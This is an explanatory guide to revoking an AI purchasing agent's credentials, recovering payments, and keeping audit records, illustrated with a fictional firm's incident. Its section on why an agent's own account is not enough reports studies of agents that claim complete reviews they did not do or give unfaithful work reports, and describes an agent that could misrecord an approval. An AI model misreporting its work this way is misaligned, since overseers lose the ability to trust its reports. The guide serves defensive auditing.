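OAuth 2.0 is a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorization server issues an access token, which the agent presents when it uses a service. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

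*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, defined the standard way to cancel these tokens. The agent's software sends the token to the authorization server, which invalidates it and, where applicable, other tokens based on the same permission. The final draft says that invalidation takes place immediately, but that notice may reach some servers later than others.

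The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Fennick should revoke the refresh token first, because an agent that still has one can replace a revoked access token within seconds. Fennick should then try the old tokens to check that they fail. A success code from the server doesn't prove that Fennick sent the right token, because the server returns the same code for a token it doesn't recognize.

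A seller that checks each access token with the authorization server will refuse a revoked one at the next request. If the seller instead checks tokens offline, it will accept the revoked token until it expires, because it looks only at the signature and expiry time, and revocation changes neither.

### How much a revoked token can still spend

If sellers check tokens offline, the most an agent can spend after revocation is its spending rate multiplied by the token's lifetime. On average it can spend half of that, assuming that revocation is equally likely at any moment in the token's life. For a rate *r* and a lifetime *T*:

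maximum exposure = *r* × *T*, and average exposure = *r* × *T* / 2.

The table shows the research agent's exposure if it used access tokens, renewed each one only when it expired, and spent its usual $0.10 a minute.

| Token lifetime | Maximum exposure | Average exposure | Renewals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.50 dollars | 0.25 dollars | 288 |
| 15 minutes | 1.50 dollars | 0.75 dollars | 96 |
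| 60 minutes | 6.00 dollars | 3.00 dollars | 24 |
| 4 hours | 24.00 dollars | 12.00 dollars | 6 |

Cutting the token's lifetime from 60 minutes to five saves this agent an average of 2.75 dollars per revocation, which is hardly worth the effort. For an agent that spends 90 dollars a minute, as the procurement agent did during its fault, the same change would save an average of 2,475 dollars if no other limit applied. A thief may spend much faster than the agent normally does, so the lifetime should depend on the most someone could spend with the token.

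Short token lifetimes make the agent more dependent on the authorization server. If the server is down for ten minutes, an agent with five-minute tokens will have to stop, while an agent with 60-minute tokens has about a one-in-six chance of needing a renewal during the outage.

A status list lets sellers detect revocation without asking about each token separately. The issuer publishes a list with an entry for every token, and each token contains the list's address and its own position in the list. The seller downloads the list and looks up the entry. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) specifies the format for several common types of signed token. By 3 November 2026, it was in the queue for final editing before publication as a standard.

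Sellers may save a copy of the list to avoid downloading it for every purchase. If they update the copy every ten minutes, a revoked token can work for up to ten more minutes, and the research agent's budget could lose up to one dollar in that time. A token that expires after five minutes has a lower maximum loss, even without a list. Status lists are therefore most useful for credentials that last for days or months.

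### Wallet keys and sessions

An ordinary blockchain wallet has no issuer that can cancel its signing key. Anyone with a copy of the key can sign payments for as long as the wallet contains money. If someone steals the key, Fennick has to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

Wallet services reduce this risk by keeping the key away from the agent. Coinbase signs inside an isolated computing environment, and each use of the key requires the operator's Wallet Secret. Circle's *Agent Wallets* describes keys split into two shares, neither of which the agent sees. With either service, the operator can revoke the agent's access to the service without replacing the key.

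Circle's agent wallets use login sessions for access. Circle emails the owner a one-time code, and the resulting session lasts 28 days. Sessions for Polygon's agent wallets last six months, according to Polygon's *Setup and wallets*. At its usual rate, the research agent would spend 4,032 dollars in 28 days if neither its balance nor another limit stopped it, so the operator needs a way to end a session early.

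Circle's *CLI command reference* includes a logout command that clears the session's stored credentials. Stablecoin Insider's *How to Revoke an AI Agent's Access to USDC* describes logout as local and advises repeating it on every machine where the agent ran. If logout is local, logging out on Fennick's machines may not affect a session that a thief has copied elsewhere.

The wallet's spending policy can limit the damage. Circle's *Custom policies* explains that Circle rejects requests that exceed a limit or break a rule about recipients. Fennick could allow transfers only to an address it controls, so that the thief's session could no longer pay anyone else.

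Changing the policy requires another emailed code. Circle warns that anyone who can read the owner's email can log in again and loosen the policy. Stablecoin Insider recommends tightening the policy, ending the session, and then removing the agent's access to the inbox. If a thief might be reading that inbox, Fennick should secure it first, or the thief could undo the other two steps.

Stablecoin Insider also warns against resetting the policy during an incident, because the defaults may allow more spending. The default limit is 100 USDC a month, so a reset would raise a limit of 10 dollars but lower one of 6,000. Even when it lowers the limit, a reset would remove any custom list of approved recipients, so tightening the existing policy is safer.

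None of this protects a wallet whose private key someone has imported into Circle's command-line tool. Circle warns that imported wallets bypass its spending policies, so the only remedy is to move the money.

The entity secret covers a whole Circle account. An operator can divide the account's wallets into sets, but the same secret authorizes operations on all of them, and Circle says the sets are not a security boundary. If all of Fennick's agents used wallets under one entity secret, rotating it would interrupt every agent's payments. To stop only one agent, Fennick would have to refuse that agent's requests in its own software.

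An operator whose entity secret is lost or stolen can reset it with a recovery file. The file has no password, so Fennick should protect it as carefully as the secret and store the two separately. Each rotation or reset produces a new file and invalidates the old one. An operator that loses both the secret and the current file can no longer send money from its existing wallets.

### Spending permissions on a blockchain

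An on-chain spending permission lets an agent draw money from an account it doesn't control. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* describes the terms, which specify who may spend which token, how much, and over what period. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, enforces these terms.

Suppose Fennick keeps its stablecoins in a main account and lets the research agent's wallet draw 200 dollars a day. To revoke the permission, Fennick finds its identifier, submits a revocation and waits for the blockchain to confirm it. Fennick then lists its permissions and checks that this one appears as revoked.

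According to Coinbase, the contract checks that the permission is still approved each time the agent tries to draw money, so every attempt after revocation fails. Sellers don't have to check anything, and revocation works the same way even if the account is with another wallet provider. Coinbase's other spending policies run on its own servers and cover only accounts in the operator's Coinbase project.

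The contract transfers money to the agent's wallet, so revocation doesn't recover what the agent has already drawn. If the research agent draws its full 200 dollars just after midnight and Fennick revokes the permission a minute later, the agent can still spend all 200. Fennick can reduce this risk by setting a smaller allowance over a shorter period, or by having the agent draw money only when it needs to pay.

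Two permissions can also have identical terms and differ only in a random number. If someone created the research agent's permission twice by mistake, the agent could still draw 200 dollars a day after one was revoked. Fennick should therefore look for every permission that names the agent's wallet.

After a theft, Fennick's first step depends on what the thief has. If the thief has only the agent's wallet, Fennick can revoke the spend permission at once. Coinbase's *Revoke spend permission* shows that this request needs a working API key and Wallet Secret. A thief who has both could create a new permission as soon as Fennick revoked the old one, so Fennick should first replace the Wallet Secret, which immediately disables the stolen one, and then use the new secret to revoke the permission.

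Fennick also shouldn't start by deleting its only API key, because it couldn't submit the revocation until it had created another, and the permission would remain in force on the blockchain in the meantime. On a Base Account, a type of wallet for the Base blockchain, the owner has to approve the revocation in the wallet itself, according to Base. The agent can keep drawing money until the owner does so, for example while the owner is asleep.

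### When the agent has sub-agents

An agent may create other agents to share its work and obtain separate tokens for them. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) points out that RFC 7009 has no way to revoke these tokens along with the parent agent's.

Suppose Fennick's research agent has three sub-agents, each spending $0.10 a minute with a 60-minute token that sellers check offline. If Fennick revokes only the research agent's token, the sub-agents can spend up to $18 more, or $9 on average. If they also have refresh tokens, they can keep spending until someone revokes the refresh tokens too.

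*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that a security tool could use to tell an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens. If Fennick's agents all used one employee's account, this would stop all of them, and the employee would have to log in again.

Chen and Su, who work at the Chinese telecommunications company China Mobile, proposed a more selective request in an Internet-Draft in April 2026. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Their request names an agent instead of a token, and offers several choices:

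- The cascade depth says how far the revocation spreads. Zero stops only the named agent, and minus one stops all of its sub-agents and any agents they created.
- A duration in seconds turns the revocation into a temporary suspension. Without one, it is permanent.
- A list of scopes, which are named permissions, removes some of them and leaves the rest. Fennick could stop an agent from placing orders but let it keep reading prices.

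The server reports how many agents and tokens it revoked, and any failures. The draft's sample reply covers one agent with three sub-agents and 15 tokens. With RFC 7009 alone, an operator might have to find and revoke each of those tokens separately.

A timed suspension has the same weakness as a limit that resets, because access returns whether or not anyone has fixed the fault. In an emergency, Fennick would do better to revoke access indefinitely and restore it by hand.

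A cascading revocation also reaches only the sub-agents that the authorization server knows about. If a sub-agent obtained its token from another company's server, Fennick would have to contact that company. The draft doesn't define how sellers learn of a revocation, although its sample reply includes a count of notifications. A seller that checks tokens offline might keep accepting revoked ones.

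The proposal was an individual draft, not a standard, and was due to expire on 29 October 2026. Its security section contained only "TBD", a serious gap because an attacker who could send this request with unlimited depth could shut down a company's whole network of agents. The sample error message was also ambiguous, since it covered both agents that didn't exist and agents the server had already revoked. Someone who mistyped an agent's name during an incident might conclude that a colleague had already stopped it.

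*OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026), a separate individual draft, relies more on limits set in advance. A sub-agent can never have broader permissions than the agent that delegated to it, and each delegation limits how many more can follow. Permissions last from 15 minutes to four hours, depending on how sensitive they are. At the research agent's rate, those lifetimes would limit losses to $1.50 and $24 per agent, respectively.

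Fane's protocol also requires notice of a revoked agent to reach every participating registry within 60 seconds. That could cut the research agent's exposure to about ten cents, but only with sellers that act on the notice. Other sellers could accept an existing token until it expired. Much of the delegation design is still untested because the reference software doesn't yet issue the chained delegation tokens the draft describes.

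### Mandates that nobody checks for revocation

Fennick might instead give the procurement agent an open mandate under AP2, the protocol created by Google. When the agent finds a purchase that meets the mandate's conditions, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase and presents both mandates. Each open mandate names the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the matching signing key.

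AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends giving an open mandate the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task. This matters because the rules for accepting a mandate don't include a check for revocation, so a mandate that Fennick has tried to withdraw would still pass. AP2's *Agent Authorization* lists three steps: verify the chain of signatures, confirm that the closed mandate hasn't changed any values fixed in the open one, and test the purchase against the conditions.

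The security and implementation pages in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* don't add a revocation check either. They say the shopping agent should provide a way to manage active mandates. But AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, because its designers assume that nobody can fully prevent malicious instructions from manipulating a model, so the controls for withdrawing a mandate need to be in ordinary software that the model can't change.

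Suppose Fennick signs an open mandate at 14:00 for repeated purchases of up to 2,400 dollars in total, and the agent immediately starts placing a 180-dollar order for connectors every two minutes. If the mandate lasted one hour, like the samples in AP2's documentation, the agent could place 13 orders by 14:24, for 2,340 dollars, before the budget limit blocked the next one. If the mandate expired at 14:05, the agent could place only three, for 540 dollars. But a five-minute mandate would be too short for a task such as waiting a week for a lower price.

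Fennick can stop a long mandate early. AP2 suggests using software to check closed mandates before the agent's key signs them. That software could also keep a list of withdrawn mandates and block signing under any of them. This works only if nobody else has a copy of the key. Fennick could also disable the key, but that would stop every mandate that names it, so each lane needs its own key.

If a thief has the key, Fennick can contact the credential provider, the service that supplies the card or payment token. The provider must verify the mandate before releasing a means of payment, so it could also refuse mandates that Fennick reports as withdrawn. AP2 doesn't require providers to do this, and Fennick should also freeze the card behind the mandate.

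AP2 could also support status lists without a new mandate format. It allows any field that the underlying credential format permits, and the specification by Looker and colleagues covers this kind of token. However, AP2's rules do not require sellers to check the list.

A custom condition might work better. AP2 lets developers define new conditions, and a seller must reject a mandate that contains a condition it doesn't recognize. If Fennick added the condition "this mandate is not on the withdrawn list", sellers that recognized it would check the list and all others would refuse the purchase. That would be safe, but the agent could buy only from sellers that had adopted the new condition.

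The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, is still working on the specification. Before relying on long-lived mandates, an operator should check whether the version it uses requires sellers or credential providers to verify that a mandate hasn't been revoked.

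## Payments already under way when the stop comes

Stopping an agent doesn't recall payments already under way. After Fennick's pause took effect, the supplier could still collect $1,620 on the nine orders already approved.

### What a frozen card still lets through

The issuer's processor can't cancel a purchase after approving it. Synctera's *Card Transaction Lifecycles* tells customers to contact the merchant instead, and Stripe gives the same advice.

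The merchant's capture may also differ from what the issuer approved:

- A late capture arrives after the authorization has expired. Stripe releases the reserved money after seven days for most merchants, but in rare cases the merchant still collects it.
- A partial capture takes only some of the money. Increase's *Card payment lifecycle* describes a merchant that ships two items separately and collects for each one as it ships. Fennick might see a charge of 100 dollars one day and 80 the next.
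- An excess capture takes more than the issuer approved, for example 195 dollars if the supplier adds shipping.
- A forced capture has no approved authorization behind it. Procurify's *Spending card (negative balance)* warns that a merchant may force a capture even after a decline, and that Stripe still pays it from the operator's balance.

Freezing a card doesn't stop late or forced captures. Lithic's *Transaction Flow* explains that Lithic can't reject late captures and that forced captures also settle. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* gives the example of a single-use card that Stripe cancels after a $15 purchase. If a forced capture of $5 then arrives, the card networks' rules require Stripe to process it, and the operator may have to dispute it afterwards.

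| What arrives after the freeze | Does money leave? | What Fennick can do |
|---|---|---|
| New authorization | No | Check who sent it |
| Capture of an approved order | Yes | Ask the supplier for a refund |
| Late capture | Yes | Ask for a refund, or dispute the charge |
| Partial capture | Yes, and more may follow | Ask the supplier to cancel the rest |
| Excess capture | Yes | Dispute the excess |
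| Forced capture | Yes | Dispute the charge if Fennick doesn't owe it |

The status of an authorization doesn't reliably show whether money has left. Stripe leaves an authorization marked "pending" after a partial capture, and "expired" if the merchant captures the full amount after the expiry. Someone at Fennick who looked only for "closed" authorizations would miss both kinds of payment. The list of transactions shows what the supplier has collected.

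If the supplier does nothing about five of the repeat orders, Stripe returns 900 dollars to Fennick's balance after a week. Fennick should keep that money in reserve until the supplier confirms that it has cancelled the orders. If the coding agent's top-ups use the money sooner and the supplier captures the payments late, the balance could fall below zero.

Refunds can still arrive after a stop. Stripe says a cancelled card can receive them in several situations, so Fennick doesn't need to reopen a card to get its money back.

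### Who can cancel, and until when

A merchant can often cancel a card payment for a few hours after capturing it. PayPal lets merchants void a payment they have submitted for settlement until settlement begins, after which they can only issue a refund. Settlement happens nightly, at a time that depends on the processor. If Fennick's supplier uses a similar system, a phone call at 14:20 could cancel all eight repeats, but by the next morning it might be too late for some of them.

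Fennick's software can revoke a scoped token at any time, even after giving it to the supplier. Stripe then refuses any new payment with that token. If the supplier has already used it, refunds work as they do for an ordinary card payment. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* describes a record that gives the amount captured and the reason the token stopped working. A revoked token with nothing captured is a good sign, but the supplier may still have an authorization that it hasn't captured, so Fennick should check the card as well.

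If the procurement agent has given one supplier several tokens, Fennick can cut off the supplier's access instead of revoking each token. Stripe (2026) describes an agreement between each agent and seller that either side can terminate to revoke access. Stripe creates this agreement automatically when an agent issues its first token to a seller, so Fennick should test whether the agent could restore access by issuing another token.

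A payer can cancel an x402 payment only in the short time between the agent's signature and the transfer. Payin explains that x402 payments on Ethereum and similar blockchains use the ERC-3009 signature format. Ethereum's *ERC-3009* includes an optional function for cancelling a signed payment. The payer signs a cancellation that includes the payment's random number, and if the cancellation reaches the blockchain before the payment does, the stablecoin's software refuses the payment.

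When settlement takes 200 milliseconds, the payment will almost always settle before the cancellation takes effect. Cancelling is useful mainly if a seller or facilitator is holding signed payments. The standard's sample signature lasts an hour, and in that time the research agent could sign 60 payments worth 6 dollars in total. Emptying the wallet would block all of them at once. But a payment that fails for lack of money can succeed later if the wallet is refilled, so Fennick should leave it empty until the last signature expires.

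Nobody can cancel a stablecoin transfer after it settles. The *Agent Money Benchmark* points out that the transfer stays in place even if the agent revises its answer. The seller can return the money only by making a new transfer.

For larger purchases, Fennick could use escrow. Base's *Authorize a payment* describes a system that moves the buyer's stablecoins into an escrow account at checkout and pays the seller later. Until then, the escrow service can return the money. The buyer can also reclaim it without the service's help, but only after the authorization expires.

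To stop a bank transfer, the sender has to ask its bank, and the chance of success depends on the type of transfer. ACH, the network that carries most routine US bank payments, lets a sender reverse a duplicate payment within five banking days, but the recipient may already have withdrawn the money. Instant transfers are final within seconds, so the sender can only ask for the money back.

| Payment | Who can cancel it | Until when | Remedy afterwards |
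|---|---|---|---|
| Card authorization | Merchant | Settlement begins | Refund, then dispute |
| Scoped token | Operator | The seller uses it | Same as for a card |
| Signed stablecoin payment | Payer, if the stablecoin allows it | The transfer reaches the blockchain | Voluntary refund |
| Stablecoins in escrow | Escrow service, or the payer after expiry | The seller collects | Voluntary refund |
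| Settled stablecoin transfer | Nobody | Not applicable | Voluntary refund |
| Bank transfer | Sender's bank, on request | Usually when the bank accepts the order | Recall or reversal, which may fail |

### Subscriptions and stored cards

Subscription renewals and other charges that a merchant starts can continue after the agent stops. Each charge normally needs a new authorization, so freezing the Stripe card should block it, but charges can resume when someone unfreezes the card.

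For a lasting stop, cancelling the card is more selective than deactivating the cardholder, which stops every card that person or company holds. If Fennick's two cards shared a cardholder, the coding agent's top-ups would fail too.

A declined renewal doesn't end the contract. The merchant may continue the service and send Fennick an invoice, so Fennick should also cancel the subscription with the merchant and keep the confirmation.

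Free trials are easy to miss because they cost nothing at first. A merchant may check the card with a zero-dollar authorization, which Stripe approves by default if the card passes basic security checks. After an incident, Fennick should look for these authorizations in the agent's card history, since each may lead to a charge weeks later.

Ramp's agent cards refuse subscriptions and any other charge to a stored card, according to Ramp's *Limits & restrictions*. Spendesk also rules out subscriptions on its single-use cards, which aren't specifically for agents. Stripe can cancel a card after a chosen number of payments, so Fennick could buy a three-month subscription with a card that closes after the third payment.

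According to Orb, a billing company, a seller can charge a recurring scoped token several times, up to its maximum, and Stripe rejects charges to a revoked token. Revoking the token therefore stops that seller's charges without disabling the card.

### Recovering the 1,440 dollars

By nine the next morning, the supplier has captured three of the eight repeat orders, for 540 dollars. The other five, worth 900 dollars, are only authorized. Fennick should work in this order:

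1. Call the supplier and ask it to stop shipping the repeats. Fennick should give all eight order numbers and say that the 13:58 order stands, because otherwise the supplier might cancel the wrong one. It should repeat the request in writing.
2. Ask the supplier to reverse the five authorizations. Stripe then marks each one "reversed" and returns the 900 dollars to Fennick's balance. If the supplier cancels the orders but forgets the reversals, the money stays on hold for about a week.
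3. Ask for a refund of the three captured orders. If the goods have already left, Fennick should ask how to return them and keep the tracking numbers.
4. Match each refund to an order. Stripe warns that it may link a refund to the wrong authorization or to none, so Fennick should ask the supplier for a reference number.
5. Dispute any captured charge that the supplier won't refund.

If the supplier agrees to everything, Fennick pays only for the genuine order. If it reverses the five authorizations but refuses the refunds, Fennick has paid 720 dollars for four boxes of connectors. Keeping the extra boxes might make sense if Fennick will use them soon, since returning them takes time and postage.

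A dispute is a request to the card network to reverse a charge. Fennick can't dispute the five uncaptured orders, because Stripe's *Issuing disputes* rules out disputing an authorization. To dispute the other three, it has to choose a reason, and Stripe's *Dispute reasons* lists what each reason requires.

| Reason | When it fits | Fennick's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | The supplier charged twice for one purchase | The agent placed a separate order each time |
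| Not received | The supplier collected the money but never delivered | The supplier may prove delivery |
| Canceled | Fennick cancelled and returned the goods, but got no refund | The cancellation must follow the supplier's policy |
| No valid authorization | The supplier captured too much, or after the authorization expired | These three captures were on time and for the right amount |
| Fraudulent | Nobody at the company took part in the purchase | Fennick's own agent placed the order |

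Fennick would probably lose a dispute filed as "Duplicate", because the supplier wins if it can prove that the charges were for different purchases, and it has a separate order number for each. If the goods never arrive, "Not received" is better. If they arrive and Fennick sends them back, it should use "Canceled". Both require Fennick to try to settle the matter with the supplier first, so the phone call is also evidence that it tried.

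"No valid authorization" would apply to some of the unusual captures described earlier. In one of Stripe's examples, a merchant with approval for 75 dollars collects 92, and the operator disputes the extra 17. Fennick would have to check the network's rules first, because they allow some types of business to collect more than the authorized amount.

Card networks reject a "Canceled" dispute submitted within 15 days of the cancellation, so Fennick has to wait until the sixteenth day. Stripe's final deadline is 110 days after the transaction clears, but some network deadlines are shorter. Mastercard allows 80 days from the transaction date for duplicates, incorrect amounts and authorization disputes, and Visa allows 65 days for authorization disputes.

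After creating a dispute, Fennick has to submit it to the network as a separate step. It gets only one attempt per charge and can't add evidence later, although it can withdraw the dispute within 24 hours. Stripe suggests that agents could find overcharges and file disputes automatically, but because Fennick can't try again, a person should read each dispute before it is submitted.

The process usually takes 30 to 90 days. It has four stages of up to 30 days each, so it could take 120 days if both sides contest every stage.

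### Legal rights to cancel or recall a payment

Consumers have more legal rights to reverse a payment than businesses such as Fennick do.

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. A consumer can stop a recurring payment by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering it is missing can lose at most 50 dollars to a thief's use of it, but the loss can be much higher if they report it later. For credit cards, Regulation Z generally caps a consumer's liability for unauthorized use at 50 dollars. It also lets consumers dispute billing errors, including charges for goods that never arrived.

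Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts. According to Stripe, most of Regulation Z doesn't apply to business credit cards either, though its protection against unauthorized use does. Fennick's virtual card draws on money already in its Stripe balance, so it may not count as a credit card.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code is the main law on wire transfers for US businesses. A company can cancel a wire if its bank receives the request in time to act on it before accepting the order. After that, the bank generally has to agree to the cancellation. If the recipient's bank has also accepted the payment, the company can cancel only in a few cases, such as a duplicate sent by mistake. If someone takes money from a business account by ACH without permission, the company's bank has about two banking days to return the charge, compared with 60 days for a consumer account.

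The main EU law on cancelling payments is the second Payment Services Directive, which the EU has been preparing to replace. Under it, a payer generally can't cancel a transfer after the bank receives the order. The payer can cancel a direct debit or a transfer scheduled for a later date until the end of the business day before the payment is due. When the seller initiates the payment, as with a card, the payer can't cancel after consenting.

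The directive normally requires a bank to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, and customers have up to 13 months to report one. A consumer may have to cover the first 50 euros of the loss if a thief used a lost or stolen card, or more if the consumer was grossly negligent. Consumers can also reclaim some charges within eight weeks if they agreed to pay without knowing the exact amount and the seller took more than they could reasonably expect. Separate EU rules let consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days.

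European businesses can give up many of these protections in their contract with the bank, which may change the rules on cancellation, remove the 50-euro limit or shorten the 13-month reporting period. Some member states treat very small businesses as consumers for these purposes. The 14-day right to withdraw doesn't cover business purchases.

### Does an agent's mistake count as unauthorized?

Many of these protections apply only to unauthorized payments, and the repeat orders probably don't qualify. Under Regulation Z, unauthorized use means someone used the card without permission and the cardholder got no benefit. Fennick gave the agent the card and will receive connectors unless the supplier cancels the orders. The card networks' definition of fraud doesn't help either, because it requires the cardholder to deny taking part. Stripe also tells cardholders to check that they didn't make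 the purchase by mistake before they report fraud.

Fennick could argue that it authorized only one of the nine orders. But neither the supplier nor the issuer could see that instruction, and every order was within the card's limits. Most US states also recognize contracts that software makes on a company's behalf, even if no person reviewed them. A signed mandate for a single order would strengthen Fennick's argument.

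A better argument may be that the sale itself was a mistake. Under US contract law, a buyer can sometimes cancel a mistaken order if the seller had reason to know of the mistake. Nine identical orders in 16 minutes are fairly good evidence that something had gone wrong.

Theft is different, because a thief who copies Fennick's card number has no permission to use it. Fennick should cancel the card before reporting the fraud, since it can lose the right to dispute charges approved after a fraud report on the card. Stripe may also reject a fraud dispute if the card has already had more than 35 in the previous 120 days, and the card networks set minimum amounts for disputes. A thief who made hundreds of small purchases could therefore cause losses that Fennick can't dispute.

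The hardest case is when an attacker has manipulated the agent, as happened with Bankrbot. The account holder can say that the attacker had no permission to spend the money, but the bank can reply that the payment came from the customer's own agent, using a valid credential.

It is also unclear how rules written for people apply to software. Under Regulation E, if a consumer gives someone a card, that person's payments generally don't count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. If an AI agent counts as such a person, the consumer is liable for its mistakes until then. If it is only a tool, its payments may count as the consumer's own. Umoh (October 2026) treats it as an open question who is responsible when an agent follows its rules but makes the wrong decision. Until the law is clearer, anyone who revokes an agent's permission to pay should tell the bank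 or card issuer immediately and keep proof of when they did.

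## What to record for every purchase

To contest a charge, or to prove when it told its bank to stop paying, Fennick needs records made at the time. A card charge shows that 180 dollars went to a supplier, but not which agent placed the order, what the parts were for or whether anyone had allowed the purchase.

Gong proposes an "evidence envelope" for each payment that would hold the mandate, the budget, the seller's identity, the version of the spending policy, the quote, the payment, the delivery receipt, the reconciliation with the accounts and the result of any referral to a person. No common format exists yet, so each operator has to choose its own fields.

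### A completed record

The table gives Fennick's record of the genuine connector order, with the system that should write each field.

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase ID | P-1047 | Fennick's purchasing software |
| Time of request | 12 November 2026, 18:58:04 UTC (13:58 at Fennick) | Fennick's server |
| Agent and version | Procurement agent, release 3.2 | The software that starts the agent |
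| Acting for | Production department, Fennick Instruments | Purchasing software |
| Workflow run | Restocking run 5512, for requisition R-208 | Workflow software |
| Budget and balance | Parts lane, 5,000 dollars a month; 2,580 left before, 2,400 after | Spending check |
| Credential | Parts card, by its Stripe card ID | Stripe |
| Item | One box of connectors, part C-12 | Supplier's order confirmation |
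| Seller | Vendor V-031 | Fennick's list of approved suppliers |
| Quoted amount | 180.00 dollars | Saved copy of the supplier's checkout page |
| Charged amount | 180.00 authorized on 12 November, 180.00 captured on 13 November | Stripe |
| Rule that allowed it | PARTS-02, version 7: approved supplier, at most 500 dollars | Spending check |
| Human approval | Not required under PARTS-02 | Approval system |
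| Outcome | Supplier's order 77120, received 16 November | Supplier and warehouse |

The purchasing software should create the purchase ID before the agent tries to pay, so that refused attempts have IDs too. If the software resends a request after a network error, it should keep the same ID, because it is still the same purchase. The agent shouldn't create the IDs, because it could lose track of them in a crash, as Lobstar Wilde lost track of its tokens.

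The requisition number identifies the need behind the purchase. Fennick's nine connector orders would have nine purchase IDs but only one requisition, for one box.

The release number should cover the model, the instructions and the tools together, since a change to any of them can change what the agent buys. The rule needs a version number because it can change too. If Fennick cuts the purchase limit to 100 dollars next week, an auditor who looks up PARTS-02 afterwards might conclude that the 180-dollar order broke it. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) describes a format for agents' rules in which every rule has an identifier and every edition of the rules has a version number and dates.

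When a purchase doesn't need human approval, entering "not required" in the approval field is better than leaving it blank. A blank could also mean that the approval system was down or that somebody forgot to connect it.

Recording every purchase takes little storage, even for an agent that buys constantly. If the record of each of the research agent's 1,440 daily purchases is two kilobytes, a year of records takes up about one gigabyte, so Fennick has no reason to keep only a sample.

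### Refusals, pauses and changes to limits

A refused attempt needs the same fields as a purchase, plus the system that refused it and the reason. For x402 payments, the operator and its wallet service may have the only record of a refusal, because a request refused before signing never reaches the blockchain. For card payments, Fennick has to save Stripe's notices of declined charges as well as its own server's log, because the log misses attempts on a frozen card.

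Fennick also needs a record of every action that changes what an agent can spend. For the pause during the incident, it would contain:

- the lane and credential: parts lane, parts card
- the change: card status from active to inactive
- who ordered it: employee 0118, finance
- the reason: repeated connector orders
- when the employee ordered it: 14:13
- when Stripe confirmed it: 14:15

The first of the two times shows how long people took to decide, and the second shows how long the system took to respond. With only the second, Fennick couldn't tell whether to give finance more authority or to fix its software.

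For a change to a limit, the record should give the old and new amounts. For a revocation, it should identify the credential and any replacement. If a program paused the lane, the record should name the rule that triggered the pause, not the employee on duty.

Temporary exceptions are easy to forget. Mavračić's format requires each one to have an approver, a justification and a fixed period. If Fennick raises the parts card's limit for the rest of the month, the record should also include the date the increase ends.

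### Why the agent's own account is not enough

Agents often report work they didn't do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared each final report with the files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent hadn't opened every file. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

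These were file reviews, not purchases, and several of the models now have newer versions. But a purchasing agent writes the same kind of report when it tells finance that it compared three quotes or that the goods arrived. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. The claims included misreported observations and overstated success. The study shows what kinds of false claim occur, but it can't show how often they occur because it started from admitted errors.

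Smyth and colleagues could catch the false reports because software around each agent had recorded its actions. A log like that is worth keeping, provided the agent can't edit it. The agent's own summary is also worth keeping because no other system can provide the agent's stated reason for choosing a supplier. Fennick should label the summary as the agent's explanation and not copy it into fields such as "delivered".

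Approvals need particular care. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server that issues permissions has none for that email, so the firm's statement is false.

At Fennick, an employee might click "OK" when the agent asks in a chat whether to order connectors. The agent could then record that click as approval for any of the nine orders. A usable approval comes from a system separate from the agent, predates the payment, and includes the supplier, the item and the amount. Zhao points out that even this can't show what the approver understood.

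Zhao also found that a current draft standard for agents' audit logs requires recording the action but not details such as the recipient. An entry reading "payment made" would meet that requirement but be almost useless to Fennick.

### What the payment services record

Stripe copies the labels on a card into the record of each authorization and transaction. On a single-use card, a label can hold the purchase ID. Fennick's parts card stays open for months, so all nine connector orders would have the same labels, naming the agent and the lane. Fennick's server should save Stripe's authorization ID in the purchase record when it approves a charge.

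AWS's payment service creates a trace record, called a span, for each request. AWS's *Observability with Amazon CloudWatch* lists what a span contains, including the session, the amount, the session's total and remaining budget, the seller's wallet address and a request ID. The service also records the creation and deletion of sessions. None of this reaches the operator's logs until someone sets up delivery.

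The span includes the agent's name only if the calling software supplies it, so the name could be missing or wrong. The session ID is better evidence of which agent it was if each agent has its own session and can't use another's. The listed fields don't include the item, the workflow run or the reason for the purchase.

Ramp shows an agent's purchase as an ordinary transaction on the fund that paid for it, so Fennick can see which budget was used. The audit log attributes the purchase to the agent acting for a particular employee. The agent supplies the receipt, the memo and the accounting category. A memo such as "connectors for restocking" is therefore the agent's own claim, even though it appears in the company's expense system.

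Fireblocks describes two records of a stablecoin payment that are outside the agent's control: the transfer on the blockchain, and the facilitator's record of the payment's status, amount and transaction hash (the transfer's identifier). Fennick doesn't run the facilitator, so it may have only the blockchain record. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, distinguishes such transfers from receipts and logs. The transfer proves that an amount of a given currency went to an address, but Fennick needs the seller's response as evidence of which data file it paid for.

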